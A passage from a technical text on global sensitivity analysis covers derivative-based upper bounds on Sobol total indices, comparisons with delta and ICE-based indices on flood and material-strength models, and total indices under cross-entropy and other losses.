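Derivative-based measures average the squared slope of the model over the input distribution:

D = E[(∂f/∂Xj)²].

Their main use is as a cheap upper limit on the total index. With independent inputs,

Tj ≤ C · D / Var(f(X)),

where C is the Poincaré constant, which depends only on the distribution of feature j. For a normal feature it is the variance, and for a uniform feature on a range of width w it is w²/π². The bound follows from a theorem that a function of one variable can vary only so much if its slopes are small. We hold the other features fixed, so that f is a function of Xj alone. Its variance is then at most C times its average squared slope. Averaging over the other features and dividing by Var(f(X)) gives the bound.

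For X1 + X2·X3 with independent standard normal inputs, D is 1 for every input and the output variance is 2, so each bound is 0.5, equal to the input's total index.

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, applied the bound to a flood model of the French river Vienne with 37 inputs. The software computed the slopes for all the inputs together, and the amount of computation did not depend on the number of inputs. Backpropagation does the same for a neural network. The study used 20,000 runs as a demonstration, while other industrial studies use between 100 and 1,000. The bounds for 32 inputs were close to zero, which left five to examine.

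| Input | Total index | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Friction in the main channel, section 11 | 0.456 | 0.625 |
| Riverbed slope, section 11 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| River flow | 0.239 | 0.235 |
| Friction in the main channel, section 12 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Riverbed slope, section 12 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Two bounds fall slightly below the index because both columns contain sampling error. The bound is useful only if the constant C is accurate. An older, looser value gave a bound of 1.84 for the riverbed slope at section 11, although no total index can exceed 1.

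The slope also depends on the scale of the feature. Roustant and colleagues take X1 + X2, with standard normal inputs, and replace each input with its percentile. The output and the total indices of 0.5 stay the same, but the bounds become infinite because the output changes extremely fast near the first and last percentiles. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a version of the bound that can give slopes less weight in some parts of a feature's range. With the right weights, the bound in this example returns to 0.5.

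Small ripples cause a similar problem. In X1 + 0.01·sin(1000·X2), with standard normal inputs, the sine term contributes 0.005% of the variance, yet D is about 50 for X2 and 1 for X1. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) likewise finds that derivative-based measures identify the influential inputs less reliably than its own scores do when the function is noisy.

The bound does not apply to random forests, because their predictions change in steps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, even for a feature with a large total index.

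### A comparison on a material-strength model

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied several of these measures to the same simulation, which predicts the stress in a material from ten uncertain parameters. They fixed the temperature, strain and strain rate, and treated the parameters as independent. They computed the Sobol and delta indices using a surrogate model trained on 1,000 runs, then checked the Sobol indices against two million runs and the delta indices against ten million.

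Input 6 explained about 70% of the variance by itself, input 3 about 10% and input 7 about 5%. The interaction between inputs 3 and 6 added 6%, and the one between inputs 6 and 7 added 3%. The total index of input 3 is therefore about twice that of input 7.

Delta also ranked input 6 first, but it put input 7 above input 3, and the three scores were much closer together. Inputs 4 and 8 were unimportant by both measures. Francom and Nachtsheim attribute the different ranking to changes in the output distribution that variance doesn't capture. For example, fixing input 3 at three quarters of its range gives the stress distribution two peaks.

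The derivative-based bounds needed only 200 runs. They correctly ruled out inputs 4 and 8 and showed that no other input could matter as much as input 6. But the bound for input 6 was as high as 1.6, which is uninformative because an input's share of the variance cannot exceed 1.

Both rankings of inputs 3 and 7 are valid. An engineer who wants to reduce the squared error of the predicted stress should study input 3 first. Delta is more relevant to someone who wants to know which input changes the whole distribution of stress, although it isn't tied to a particular loss function.

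### An index from individual curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Averaging these curves gives the partial dependence curve, which can be flat even when every individual curve is steep. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) turns the ICE curves into an index by averaging their standard deviations.

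The test function has three independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. It equals 0.2·X1 + 5·X2 when X3 is positive and 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 otherwise.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ICE index | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Standard deviation across curves | 0 | 0 | 1.449 |

The total indices of X2 and X3 differ only by sampling error, but the ICE index ranks X2 higher. Palar and colleagues explain that the total index describes a share of variance and the ICE index an average response. The two are still closely related. The numerator of the total index is the average variance of the ICE curves, and an average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The squares of the last two rows of the table add up to about 8.4 for both X2 and X3, which is the output variance.

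The ranking differs only because the ICE index averages standard deviations instead of variances. Every curve for X2 has the same spread, while the curves for X3 range from flat (when X2 is near zero) to a jump of 10. Averaging variances gives more weight to the curves with large effects. On another benchmark, the five-input Friedman function, the ICE and total indices ranked the inputs in the same order, except for two inputs that play identical roles.

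The ICE index is in the same units as the prediction, and the curves it is computed from show the sign and shape of the effect. Palar and colleagues also compute the correlation between each curve and the average curve to find features whose effect changes direction between cases. But the method needs a grid of predictions for every case, so it takes more computation than the column-swapping design. It also assumes independent inputs.

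### Total indices for other losses

One form of the total index measures how much the lowest achievable loss rises when we remove a feature and refit the model. This form also works with losses other than squared error.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, where the loss is −log p if the model gave probability p to the class that occurred. The best predictions are the true class probabilities, and their expected loss is the entropy of the class given the features, which measures the remaining uncertainty. The index is therefore the entropy of Y given all features except j, minus its entropy given all features. This difference is the conditional mutual information between Y and Xj given the other features. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and it is zero exactly when feature j adds no information about the class.

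Cross-entropy and squared error can rank features differently. Suppose a model predicts loan defaults for two equally large groups of applicants. In one group, a yes-or-no feature, A, moves the probability of default between 40% and 60%. In the other, another yes-or-no feature, B, moves it between 0% and 18%. Each feature is yes half the time, is independent of everything else, and has no effect in the other group.

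| Total index before normalising | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0050 | 0.0041 |
| Cross-entropy, in bits | 0.015 | 0.048 |

Feature A is slightly more important than feature B for squared error because it moves the probability further. For cross-entropy, B is about three times as important as A because it identifies applicants who never default. Cross-entropy is a natural choice when the probabilities themselves matter, particularly those close to 0 or 1.

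Accuracy is a less suitable loss because the index can be zero for an informative feature, although Reyero Lobo and colleagues list accuracy among the losses for which the index is zero only for null features. If a feature moves the probability of "yes" between 60% and 90%, the best guess is "yes" in both cases, so removing the feature does not reduce accuracy.

A model that predicts a whole distribution for a numerical response can use the same logarithmic loss, with densities in place of probabilities. The index then detects changes in spread. In the earlier example with the two uniform distributions, the feature carries 0.46 bits of information about the response, even though its total index under squared error is zero.

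### The case for variance

With independent inputs, variance splits exactly into main effects and interactions, unlike delta and HSIC. An analyst can say that input 6 explains 70% of the variation in stress and that its interaction with input 3 explains another 6%. Deltas do not add up in this way. In the example with the jump, the normal feature already has a delta of 1, but the jump still scores 0.002. Francom and Nachtsheim consider delta powerful but, for similar reasons, harder to interpret.

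A variance also converts into the units of the output if we take its square root. Suppose predicted house prices have a standard deviation of €100,000 and floor area has a total index of 0.25. If we know every input except floor area, the typical remaining error in the predicted price is √0.25 × €100,000 = €50,000. Palar and colleagues recommend using variances to add up contributions and standard deviations to read them in the original unit.

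The strongest reason to use variance is its link with squared error. If the penalty for a mistake is proportional to its square, the numerator of the total index measures exactly how much the expected penalty rises when the feature is unknown and all the others are known. Many regression models train on squared error, so the index also matches their training objective.

We can often keep these advantages by changing the output instead of the measure, as with the event "output above 5". This also works when an input affects the output's spread. When Y has mean X1 and variance X2, the expected squared distance between Y and m(X), given X, is X2. If we decompose the variance of that quantity instead of m, X2 gets an index of 1 and X1 gets 0. In practice, this requires a second model trained to predict the first model's squared errors. Squared errors are noisy, so the second model may need much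 more data than the first.
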